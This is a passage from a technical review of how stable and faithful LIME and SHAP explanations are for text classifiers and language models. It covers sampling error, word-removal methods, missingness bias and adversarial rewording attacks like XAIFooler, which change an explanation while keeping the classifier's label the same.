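There is little data on how much repeated explanations of language models vary. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports repeating an explanation ten times with 64 perturbed inputs. The attributions barely changed for GPT-3.5 and varied more for Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, but the test used a single prompt ("What is the meaning of life?"), and all three models are now old. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports noticeable variation in Kernel SHAP between runs,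 but it gives no figures and does not separate reruns from changes to the input and background data. Neither paper gives an error rate that an auditor could use for a current model.

### Recent results on tables and images

Newer experiments on tabular data found more stable explanations. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, using 12 features. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP with 1,500 samples and 0.944 for LIME with 5,000. For both methods, two runs typically had the same top three features.

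Conti and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times each on 50 records from each of four tabular datasets. They measured how far down the feature ranking one can go before variation between runs makes the attributions of different features overlap too much. For a random forest, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% to 100% of the records, depending on the dataset. On two of the datasets, SHAP's attributions were practically identical in every run. When a dataset has few columns, SHAP's usual number of samples can cover every subset of features, which leaves no random error.

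SHAP's advantage on tables doesn't carry over to long texts. A review with a hundred tokens has about 10³⁰ subsets, so even 8,000 samples cover a negligible share of them. In Burger and colleagues' test, LIME kept over 80% of its top five words on film reviews, while Kernel SHAP kept half or three quarters of its top five on Yelp, depending on the number of samples. The two tests used different texts and removal methods, so they don't prove that LIME is more stable on text, but results on tables aren't grounds for assuming that SHAP is.

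Results for images fall somewhere in between. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten LIME runs on each of 100 images, with each image divided into the same regions every time. Agreement on the ranking of the top ten regions averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### More samples, or fewer features

Increasing the budget reduces random error in practice as well as in theory, but it is harder to know how large a budget is enough. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026), raising LIME's budget from 100 to 5,000 on a diabetes dataset steadily lowered the variance of its attributions.

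Zhou and colleagues proposed S-LIME to make that decision automatically. It builds the explanation one feature at a time. At each step it finds the two features most strongly correlated with whatever part of the model's output the surrogate doesn't yet explain. It then tests whether the leader would probably still lead in a new sample. The condition is

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z_α × √(2s²/n)

where ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the two estimated correlations, n is the number of samples, s² is the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample, and z_α is the cut-off for the chosen error rate α (1.645 for 5%). The 2 is there because both the current sample and the imagined new one are subject to chance. If the test fails with a p-value of p, S-LIME estimates that it needs n × (z_α/z_p)² samples and starts again. With 1,000 samples and a p-value of 0.20, that means about 3,800. With a p-value of 0.45 it means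 about 170,000. Two features that are exactly tied would keep it running for ever, so the user has to set a maximum.

Zhou and colleagues compared 20 runs each of LIME and S-LIME on a breast-cancer case. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. For the top feature alone, LIME scored 0.61. Its top two features were always the same pair, so this score implies that one ranked first in 15 runs and the other in five. S-LIME, with up to 10,000 samples, always gave the same top four features, and only the fifth varied. On a harder task, predicting sepsis from 600 hourly measurements per patient, LIME's scores for two patients ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, while S-LIME's ranged from 0.78 to 1.0 with up to 100,000 samples. None of these tests used text.

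Using fewer features also helps. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, had SHAP score whole sentences instead of tokens and found less variation between runs. A review with ten sentences has few enough subsets to query them all. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses even fewer features in one example, where a model classifies the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" by industry and only "AI" and "lending" count as features. Four queries give the exact Shapley values for the technology category, 0.55 for "AI" and −0.22 for "lending". But someone has to choose the features in advance, and the explanation can't show the influence of any word left out.

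### Error bars and methods without random sampling

A user who can't run enough samples can at least report the uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues mention a Bayesian version of LIME, which starts from prior assumptions about the attributions, updates them with the model's outputs and produces a range of plausible values for each feature. If the range for "dull" is 0.08 to 0.14 and the range for "slow" is 0.10 to 0.16, the reader can see that their order is uncertain. Repeating ordinary LIME or SHAP with different seeds gives similar information without priors. Ten runs of 1,000 samples take about as much computation as one run of 10,000, and their average is usually about as accurate, but they also show how much the attributions vary between runs. Neither approach covers the uncertainty from the choice of bandwidth or removal method.

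Other methods remove the randomness. One version of LIME groups the existing training records into clusters and fits the surrogate to those near the input, instead of generating random copies. As Zhou and colleagues note, this requires access to the training data and enough records close to the input, and an outside auditor may have neither. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, calculates its values from the structure of the trees, so it requires access to the model's internals. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), ten runs of TreeSHAP on the same input gave identical results, while Kernel SHAP's results varied slightly.

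Yang and colleagues trained a second language model to predict Shapley values directly from the text. It takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and always produces the same values for the same text, even when they are wrong. It has to be trained on texts whose attributions have already been calculated by a slower method. In their tests, 5,000 texts were enough for good accuracy.

### Repeatable explanations can still be wrong

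Fixing the seed repeats the random error along with the explanation. Suppose the true attributions are 0.12 for "dull" and 0.10 for "slow", but the sample drawn with seed 42 gives 0.09 and 0.13. Every run with seed 42 will then wrongly rank "slow" above "dull".

A shared seed can also hide how large the random error is. Patel tested whether grouping people's ages into bands changed LIME's rankings. With the same seed before and after the grouping, the median rank correlation was at least 0.986. Two runs on the unchanged data with different seeds agreed less, at 0.944. Using one seed is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the age bands, but someone who saw only the same-seed comparisons would think LIME is more stable than it is.

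Fixing the seed also lets a company under audit choose which explanation to show. If a feature appears in the top five in 70% of runs, a company that tries ten seeds has a 97% chance of finding at least one that leaves it out. It can then publish that seed, and anyone who checks will reproduce the explanation exactly. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the seeds and reporting how often each feature appears in the top five.

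An explanation that is stable across many seeds may still describe the model poorly. In Patel's experiment, LIME's rankings were fairly consistent, but the median R² of its surrogates was only 0.545, so the typical linear surrogate captured little more than half of the weighted variation in the forest's output on the perturbed inputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested accuracy more directly with artificial data. They used three features to divide the data into regions, and in each region a particular set of three features determined the correct label. They then trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point per region. In several regions LIME mostly picked the features that define the regions, even where other features decided the label. More runs at the default sampling distance would not have revealed this error. When Zhang and colleagues drew the perturbed inputs ten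 times closer to one of the points, LIME found the right features in the same forest, which suggests that the forest had learned the local rule there and that the default distance caused the error.

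## Experiments on how words are removed

Researchers test how the removal method affects an explanation by removing the same words in several ways and comparing the results, since rerunning the explanation with a new seed leaves the method unchanged. Most of these experiments use classifiers from the BERT family, though a few recent ones use larger language models.

### Five removal methods

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A program can remove a word by changing the text, the embedding or how the model processes it. The table shows the options for removing "not" from "the film is not good".

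| Removal method | What the model processes | Works with black-box access? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "the film is good" | Yes |
| Mask or unknown token | "the film is … good", with a placeholder in the gap | Partly |
| Zero vector | The full sentence, with zeros as the embedding of "not" | No |
| Blocked attention | The full sentence, but the other words cannot draw on "not" | No |
| Infilling | "the film is very good", "the film is really good" and so on | Yes |

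An auditor with black-box access can type a placeholder into the text, but the model may process it as ordinary characters instead of a special token. Infilling requires a second language model to suggest replacement words. Some versions use only the most likely suggestion, while others average the explained model's scores over several suggestions.

### A different baseline for "not good"

In the earlier example, a sentiment model gives 0.5 to an empty text, 0.9 to "good", 0.4 to "not" and 0.1 to "not good". Suppose another removal method raises the empty-text score to 0.7 and leaves the other three unchanged.

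| Order of arrival | Credit to "not" | Credit to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 |
| "good" first | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.55 | −0.05 |

The attribution of "good" moves from +0.05 to −0.05. Both results are exact Shapley values, but the original attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for "not good" and a baseline of 0.5, and the new ones sum to the difference from a baseline of 0.7. Because the baselines differ, more sampling cannot reconcile them.

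The empty set has a weight of 1/M in the Shapley formula, where M is the number of words. Raising only the baseline, the score of the text with every word removed, by 0.2 therefore lowers every attribution by 0.2/M, which is 0.1 for two words but less than 0.01 for thirty. This can change the sign of an attribution near zero, but it cannot change the ranking of the words. In practice, changing the removal method also changes the scores of texts with only some words removed, which can change the ranking. LIME gives an empty text almost no weight at its default bandwidth, so its attributions depend mostly on these partial texts.

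Auditors can run the same explanation with two removal methods, just as they can with two bandwidths. If a word's sign changes between the two methods, the statement "this word counted against the applicant" is incomplete unless the auditor also says what the original text was compared with.

### Which methods disturb a classifier least

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measured how much each of the five methods disrupts a classifier. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with ten training seeds each on two datasets. In SNLI, the classifier judges how two sentences relate, and in SST-2 it labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

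They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and recorded how far accuracy fell. Every method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method.

Mask tokens and blocked attention affected accuracy least. The largest gap between the better of the two and the third-best method ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. For BERT on film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens. For RoBERTa on the same reviews, deletion, LIME's default, was up to 4.72 points worse than blocked attention. Averaging over infills was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

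Infilling may have done poorly because it can change a text's meaning, rather than because infilled texts look strange to the classifier. Suppose a review says "the film is dull" and the infill turns it into "the film is great". A classifier that answers "positive" has classified the new text correctly, but the test counts this as an error because the original review was negative.

The good result for mask tokens may not carry over to other models either. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to predict masked words before they were trained to classify, but many current language models were never trained with mask tokens. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that even models like BERT see masked text only in that first stage of training, and that it is off-distribution for the finished classifier.

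Hase and colleagues also trained the classifier on damaged text, adding for each training text a copy with the same label and only 5% to 50% of its tokens. On SNLI this improved accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between removal methods. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. An outside auditor can't retrain someone else's model, but a customer or regulator could ask the developer to do so.

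Training on damaged text also lowered explanations' scores on standard tests. One such test removes the words an explanation picks out and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Explanations found by random search scored up to 24 points better for ordinary classifiers than for those trained on damaged text. Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set of words whose removal sends the confidence to an extreme. A high score on such a test may therefore partly reflect the classifier's erratic response to damaged text.

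### Responses that training never determined

Hase and colleagues object to using strange inputs in explanations because people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data. If the training data never contained a certain token, the model's response to it depends largely on the random weights it started with and on technical training settings. The researchers still accept that if replacing a word changes a particular trained model's score, the replacement caused the change and reporting it is accurate.

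They give the example of a BERT classifier trained on a sentiment dictionary, one word at a time. Removing the only word always leaves a single mask token, so each attribution is the word's score minus the mask token's score. Suppose "fine" scores 0.6 and the mask token scores 0.3, which gives "fine" an attribution of +0.3. A second classifier, trained with a different seed, might match the first on every word a user could enter but give the mask token 0.8. The attribution for "fine" would then be −0.2.

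An audit is usually about decisions on real inputs, so a difference of this kind is noise to the auditor, even though it is a true fact about the model. (It also gives a dishonest company something to exploit, as a later section explains.)

The disturbance can also push predictions systematically towards one class, which is called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that correctly finds a brain tumour but changes its prediction to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are covered, although the tumour is still visible. In text, if removing almost any word lowered the positive score, even "the" would appear to make a review more positive.

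Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and damaged inputs. Their tests include one of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on medical exam questions in which the string "UNKWORDS" replaces some of the words.

Their remedy, MCal, corrects the model's outputs without retraining the model. It applies one linear formula to the raw class scores, fitted so that the corrected prediction on a damaged input matches the original prediction on the intact one. Across images, text and tables, it often reduced the bias more than retraining did. A formula this simple can correct a general drift towards one class, but not an unusual response to a particular word. It also requires raw scores, which some commercial services don't provide. Another limitation is that LIME or SHAP explains the corrected model, while the uncorrected one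 still makes the decisions.

### Natural-looking infills and their critics

Infilling seems to avoid the problem, because the classifier receives only plausible text. In a method called input marginalisation, BERT predicts words for the gap, and the program averages the classifier's scores over these words, weighting each score by the word's probability. The attribution comes from comparing this average with the original score.

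In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) compared this with leaving one word out, which means deleting it and recording the change in score. They reproduced an earlier result in favour of infilling, but found that it depended on the test, which removed the highest-ranked words one at a time and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. In the earlier work, BERT had replaced the removed words in both the explanation and the test. The table shows the results for film reviews, where lower scores are better.

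| How the test removes words | Infilling | Leaving one word out |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Replacement by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |

Each method scored best when the test removed words the same way the method did, so a developer who chooses the test can influence which method scores best.

Pham and colleagues found no advantage for infilling on four other tests. In one, they deleted the top-ranked 10% of words from every text and retrained the classifier on the remaining words. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% when words were ranked by leaving one out at a time, and to 76.2% when they were ranked by infilling. Deleting random words lowered it only to 89.2%. Leaving one word out was therefore slightly better at identifying informative words, though most of the other differences in this kind of test were too small to be significant. Its rankings also agreed better with human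 highlights than infilling's did on all three datasets.

Predictable words are the main weakness of infilling. In "a group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The original sentence therefore makes up 99.97% of the average over infills, so that average can differ from the original probability by at most 0.0003. "Hot" gets an attribution near zero however much the classifier relies on it, and the attribution stayed near zero even after Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights. Predictable words are common, since BERT guessed the exact missing word 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset.

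With infilling, a word's attribution therefore depends on how hard the word is to predict from its context as well as on how the classifier uses it. This could easily mislead someone checking the classifier for discrimination. If a reference letter calls the candidate "Ms Jones", a later "she" is easy to predict and would get almost no attribution, even if the classifier penalised it.

Pham and colleagues' second explanation is that deleting one word does little damage, lowering accuracy by only 1 to 5 points. LIME's perturbed inputs, which lack about half their words, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points, so LIME has more to gain from infilling. On film reviews, LIME with BERT infills was slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME in the tests that retrained the classifier, but it did not agree better with human highlights.

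Balkır and colleagues found that BERT's suggestions for filling the gaps left by removed words varied too little, so they used a model that fills each gap with one to seven tokens. They also replaced the single attribution score for each word with two scores. Necessity measures how often the prediction changes when the word changes, and sufficiency measures how often the prediction stays the same when other words change.

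If a classifier labels "I hate women" as hate speech, the word "women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful. If its sufficiency is high, the classifier probably also flags harmless sentences about women. An ordinary attribution mixes the two scores and could hide this bias.

The infilling model can distort these scores too. A model trained on hateful posts might fill the gaps around "women" with abuse, which would make "women" look sufficient. Balkır and colleagues therefore trained theirs only on neutral text.

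### Large gains in agreement with people

Large language models can write more varied infills than BERT. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps while leaving the other words unchanged. Each explanation uses only 20 of these filled-in texts, half meant to preserve the predicted label and half meant to reverse it.

They tested the method on 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three datasets. Human annotators had marked the words that justify each label. The score is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random rankings score about 0.5.

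| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP, which groups words | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM scored 34% to 135% higher than LIME. These percentages are large partly because LIME's scores were at or below chance. One of those scores, 0.255, means that marked words ranked below unmarked ones about three times in four. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. A score so far below chance suggests a systematic effect, perhaps in how the test treats positive and negative attributions. LIME-LLM's gains over Partition SHAP were smaller, at 10% to 29%.

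More importantly, agreement with people does not prove that an explanation is faithful to the model. The annotators marked words that justify the label to a human reader, and they would have marked the same words whatever the classifier relied on. In the newsgroup example from the first section, LIME showed the classifier relying on "Posting" and "Host", which no annotator would have marked as signs of atheism. A program could also score very well without ever querying the classifier, by using a language model to underline the persuasive words.

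LIME-LLM queries the classifier, but human-like judgement can still influence its explanations. The language model receives the label it should preserve or reverse. The method gives priority to masking words that already seem important, and Mihaila and colleagues refined its instructions using other texts with marked words. They also left out every text the classifier got wrong, where its reasons are most likely to differ from a person's.

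The results also depend on the language model that writes the infills. On film reviews, the score was 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.578 with GPT-4.1. An auditor who uses such a method should record the model, its version and the instructions, because they are all part of the removal method. (A later section considers whether realistic infills protect against manipulation.)

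### Which words go missing together

Another way to avoid odd inputs is to restrict the combinations of words. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) does this using a tree of the sentence's grammatical structure. In "the film is not good", "is" is at the top of the tree, "film", "not" and "good" are below it, and "the" is below "film". SyntaxShap measures what a word adds to sets of other words, but a set can contain a word only if it also contains every word on the levels above. It may therefore add "not" to "film is good", but never to "film good". The restriction greatly reduces the number of sets, but the resulting scores don't follow the adding-up rule.

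Amara and colleagues tested this on two language models that predict the next word of a short sentence. They kept only the half of the words that each method ranked highest and measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next words changed. With Mistral 7B, the changes were smaller for SyntaxShap than for any other method on all three datasets. With the older GPT-2, replacing one token at a time did better than SyntaxShap. LIME did about as well as random attributions with Mistral 7B and slightly worse with GPT-2.

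SyntaxShap removes words by blocking attention. When Amara and colleagues instead replaced words with random tokens in their tests, the results barely changed, so the removal method does not always matter as much as it did in Hase and colleagues' experiments.

Amara and colleagues also examined 22 sentences in which Mistral 7B appeared to ignore a negation, as when it completed "A father is not a" with "father". SyntaxShap still ranked the negation as the most important word in over 80% of these cases. They conclude that faithful explanations need not match human expectations. The mismatch could also mean that the explanations are wrong, and comparing them with human expectations cannot show which is the case.

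### Current practice with generative models

LIME and SHAP explain numerical outputs, but a chatbot returns text. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method that requires access to the model's internals, stores one response and explains the probability that the model assigns to it. It keeps this response fixed and removes parts of the prompt by replacing them with the embedding of the end-of-text token.

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) studies models that directly return probabilities for a fixed set of options. A SHAP explanation with 512 perturbed inputs took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds with the faster of these models and 4 to 41 minutes with a model that writes out its answers. Repeating a request gave identical output, so these models avoid the randomness in answers described in the previous section.

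There is no standard removal method for such models. Delaunay tests deletion and a typed mask, and notes that the models never saw this mask in their original training. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, use mask tokens in a study of 50 open models and state that this avoids off-distribution effects. Hase and colleagues' argument and Delaunay's observation give reason to doubt this claim. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, compare several ways of explaining Llama 3.1, including AtMan, which alters the model's attention weights instead of the text.

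*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model for which the mask has a learned meaning, because it was trained to predict masked tokens at every position. Models that write from left to right have no such learned way to represent a missing word. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing explanation methods only under identical perturbations. This makes the comparison consistent, but Pham and colleagues found that the shared removal method can still favour one explanation method.

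Qin and colleagues also score combinations of words, but these scores depend on the removal method too. The effect of a pair is the score of both words, minus the score of each word alone, plus the baseline. For "not good", that gives 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7, which shows that the two words together lower the score. With the alternative baseline of 0.7, the effect is −0.5.

Models split text into tokens, which can be parts of words, so users must also choose whether to remove single tokens or larger units. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for explanations, gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "spending" into "sp" and "ending", so that deleting only "sp" leaves a different word. The library therefore lets users treat words, phrases or whole sentences as single features. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation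 Explainability* (2024) similarly suggests that SHAP could treat all the tokens of a word as one player.

Whole words also make models easier to compare. Qin and colleagues chose them because Llama 2 splits "Elements" into two tokens while Qwen3 keeps it as one. Splitting every word of a thirty-word text in two would raise the number of subsets from about 10⁹ to 10¹⁸. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that, with a fixed sampling budget, splitting text this finely may make token-level explanations less reliable.

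Placeholders can change how the rest of the input splits into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) found that masking 20 to 50 positions in the input to a DNA sequence model made the tokenised input 1.28 to 1.67 times as long. The model's response then reflects both the missing information and the new tokenisation.

Larger groups avoid many broken fragments, but they hide how the words inside each group contribute. If "not good" counts as one feature, nobody has to interpret the sign of "good". The phrase gets −0.4 with the original baseline and −0.6 with the alternative one.

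## Experiments that change the explanation by rewording the text

Several research groups have tested whether LIME gives nearly the same explanation for two texts that mean nearly the same thing and get the same label from a classifier. They searched for small rewordings that keep the label but change the explanation as much as possible.

The best-controlled example is XAIFooler, a program that Burger and colleagues introduced in 2023. In one test case, a patient describes a skin rash and joint pain, and the classifier's diagnosis is peptic ulcers. XAIFooler changes "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The diagnosis stays the same, but "joint" falls from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking of the most important words.

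### How XAIFooler searches for a rewording

XAIFooler tries to make the new explanation as different as possible from the original one, as measured by rank-biased overlap. It has to follow four rules:

- The classifier must give the new text the same label.
- The new text must stay close to the original in meaning, according to a program that compares sentences.
- XAIFooler may replace at most a tenth of the distinct words, or three words if the text is short.
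- The top words of the original explanation must still appear somewhere in the new one. These are the top five for film reviews, the top three for descriptions of symptoms and the top two for tweets.

Without the last rule, the program could simply replace "dull" with "boring", and "dull" would disappear from the list.

The search handles one word at a time. It skips the top words and very common words such as "the", and starts with the remaining word whose deletion changes the classifier's output most. For each word, it tries near-synonyms with the same part of speech and keeps the one that changes the explanation most. The search takes roughly three to nine minutes per text on a single graphics card.

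### How much of the change is random error

Burger and colleagues ran XAIFooler on the three kinds of text and three classifiers from their sampling-budget experiment. For comparison, they reran LIME on the unchanged texts, and also replaced random words with random near-synonyms. The table shows their results for DistilBERT, the smallest of the three classifiers.

| Texts | Measure | Unchanged text | Random rewording | XAIFooler |
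|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Absolute rank change | 4.92 | 5.90 | 10.43 |
| | Share of top five retained | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Symptoms | Absolute rank change | 1.30 | 1.72 | 3.95 |
| | Share of top three retained | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Tweets | Absolute rank change | 0.53 | 1.31 | 2.02 |
| | Share of top two retained | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

For film reviews, rerunning LIME on the unchanged text changes the word rankings 47% as much as XAIFooler's rewording does. A rerun also removes 17% of the words in the top five, about two thirds of the 25% removed after rewording. Rewording therefore removes two more words for every five reviews than a rerun does.

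Across the nine combinations of texts and classifiers, rerunning LIME accounts for 26% to 51% of the rank change and 32% to 73% of the lost top words. The share is smallest for tweets, where LIME has few words to rank and little random error.

These percentages are only a rough guide, because random error and the effect of rewording don't simply add together. If the two are independent and their squares add, as with standard deviations, rewording alone would move words in film reviews by √(10.43² − 4.92²), or about 9.2, rather than by the simple difference of 5.5.

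On the other hand, the search may exploit random error, because it compares many candidate texts and keeps the one whose explanation looks most different. If LIME draws a new sample for each candidate, part of that difference is due to chance. The most extreme of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.2 standard deviations from the mean, so even 50 reruns on an unchanged text would include one that looks unusually different. A single rerun is therefore too lenient a baseline. A better test would explain the chosen text again with new seeds.

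Random rewording involves no such selection, and on film reviews it kept as many of the explanation's top five words as rerunning the explanation on the same text did. An ordinary paraphrase of a long text may therefore change its explanation little. On tweets, random rewording removed nearly as many top words as XAIFooler did, but three replacements change more than a quarter of the words in an average tweet, and the random replacements also damaged the meaning more than XAIFooler's.

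### An earlier study with 500 samples

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* that LIME was fragile. Their program starts with the words that matter most to the classifier and tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each. When it replaced less than a tenth of the words in sentences from film reviews, with DistilBERT as the classifier, the rank correlation between LIME's attributions before and after the change averaged 0.64.

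Burger and colleagues criticise this experiment for using only 500 samples per explanation, which makes the random error about three times as large as it is with LIME's default number. They also criticise it for not reporting reruns on unchanged text, without which nobody can subtract that error.

The second criticism is that the program could replace the most important words. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a sometimes exasperating film". They compare attributions by position, so a synonym does not automatically count as a lost word. But the classifier may well respond more or less strongly to "exasperating" than to "tedious", and a correct explanation would then have to change.

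Both criticisms are fair, but they don't show how large the overstatement was. When Sinha and colleagues chose among the candidate texts at random, the correlation was 0.79, so deliberate selection accounts for 0.15 of the 0.36 drop. The other 0.21 comes from both random error and the ordinary effect of changing words. Burger and colleagues also found that explanations of short texts are fairly stable even with far fewer samples than the default, and the texts in Sinha and colleagues' experiment were single sentences.

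Sinha and colleagues' results for Integrated Gradients suggest that the small sampling budget was only part of the problem. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one and uses no random sampling, yet its correlations were almost the same as LIME's, at 0.65 with deliberate selection and 0.80 without.

### Success rates from 0% to 100%

Later work shows that the reported success of such attacks depends heavily on how researchers compare the explanations. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) repeated the attack with nine similarity measures on tweets and symptom descriptions. They counted an attack as successful if it pushed the similarity between the explanations below a threshold of 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the measure and threshold. They left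 out film reviews because generating the examples would have taken about 125 days of computing.

Much of the apparent success of these experiments came from counting synonyms as different words. In one example, a patient who is "worried" and feels "really sick" becomes "alarmed" and "real sickly" after the rewording. LIME's seven-word lists for the two versions share only "rash", "body", "feeling" and "over", which gives a Jaccard index of 4/10, but the other three words in one list are near-synonyms of the other three in the second.

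*Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) gives such pairs partial credit based on how similar the words' embeddings are. The table shows the success rates on symptom descriptions at the 50% threshold.

| Similarity measure | Original | With credit for synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words in the same position | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (total places moved) | 92% | 0% |
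| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 20% | 12% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 8% | 0% |

The credit may be too generous, because even unrelated words can have somewhat similar embeddings. When Burger used a thesaurus instead, the average success rate for the Jaccard index was 28%, compared with 8% with embeddings and 64% without any credit. Burger also applied the credit only after the search had finished, so a search designed to beat the new measure might succeed more often.

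The attacks with the strictest thresholds also damage the text. To reach 60% similarity for one description of headaches, the program only had to change "pain relievers" to "agony relievers". To reach 30%, it replaced seven words, producing phrases such as "assuming headaches" and pills that "don't appears to aiding much". XAIFooler's texts are also less natural than the originals. Its film reviews were about twice as unpredictable to a language model as the originals, and its descriptions of symptoms nearly four times.

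In *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, Burger and Walter (2025) propose counting the fewest word replacements needed to change an explanation by a given amount, and they search for these replacements with a genetic algorithm. In one example, a single replacement moves "tennis" from seventh place to first and raises its attribution from 0.04 to 3.04. Random error is unlikely to cause so large a jump. However, the replacement turns "play tennis" into "toy tennis", which hardly preserves the meaning.

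### Whether a changed explanation is a wrong one

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that even a perfect rewording is a different input, which the classifier may process differently. If the classifier relies on different words after the rewording, a faithful explanation has to change, and an attack that finds such a text has exposed a weakness in the classifier. Requiring both texts to get the same label does little to rule this out, since a classifier with two labels would meet that requirement half the time even if it chose at random.

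Ju and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model whose reasons are partly visible, because it first selects about 20% of the words in a sentence and then classifies the sentence using only those words. They searched for rewordings that kept the label but changed the selection. With a tenth of the words replaced, 31.8% of film-review sentences had a version for which the model selected none of the words it had originally selected, even counting synonyms as the same word. With a fifth replaced, the figure was 50.5%.

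This proves that the same label can depend on entirely different words. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary classifiers, because they can use every word at once and may shift more gradually, and because the search looked for the worst case for each sentence.

In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) tried to measure how much of the instability comes from the classifier. They added random noise to either the word embeddings or the classifier's output probabilities, then recomputed explanations with LIME, Kernel SHAP and the random-order method. Noise in the embeddings changed the word rankings, while noise in the outputs did not, so they concluded that the classifier was probably the main cause.

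The second half of their test may not be informative, though. Their formula has one noise term for each class. If every perturbed copy received the same noise, all the scores for a class would be shifted and scaled by the same amounts. LIME and SHAP are linear in those scores, so the ranking of the words by absolute size could not change, however unstable the methods were. Separate noise for each copy would test their stability, but with 200 samples and noise as large as theirs, it would probably have changed the rankings drastically.

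Ju and colleagues suggest testing explanations on classifiers trained to resist rewording, since these should process similar texts in similar ways. Sinha and colleagues had already tested one such classifier, with mixed results. When the rewordings were deliberately selected, its LIME correlation was lower than DistilBERT's on film-review sentences (0.57 against 0.64) but higher on news articles (0.70 against 0.65). Training a classifier to give the same label after rewording may not make it rely on the same words.

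Burger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not determine how much the classifier contributes. For a single word, an auditor can get some idea by deleting it from both texts. Suppose that deleting "joint" lowers the probability of peptic ulcers by 0.20 in the original description but by only 0.02 in the reworded one. The word's fall to eleventh place would then reflect a real change in the classifier's response. If the probability fell by 0.20 in both texts, LIME would be the more likely culprit. (LIME averages over many partial texts, so one deletion can't settle the matter.)

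### Tests of SHAP on reworded text

There is less evidence on SHAP. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) compared SHAP with LIME and Anchor, a method that explains a prediction with a simple rule. SHAP was the most stable of the three, but its lead was smaller when the documents were slightly changed. The study's version of SHAP groups words by a fixed procedure, which helps it produce the same results when rerun on an unchanged text but doesn't guarantee similar results on a reworded one.

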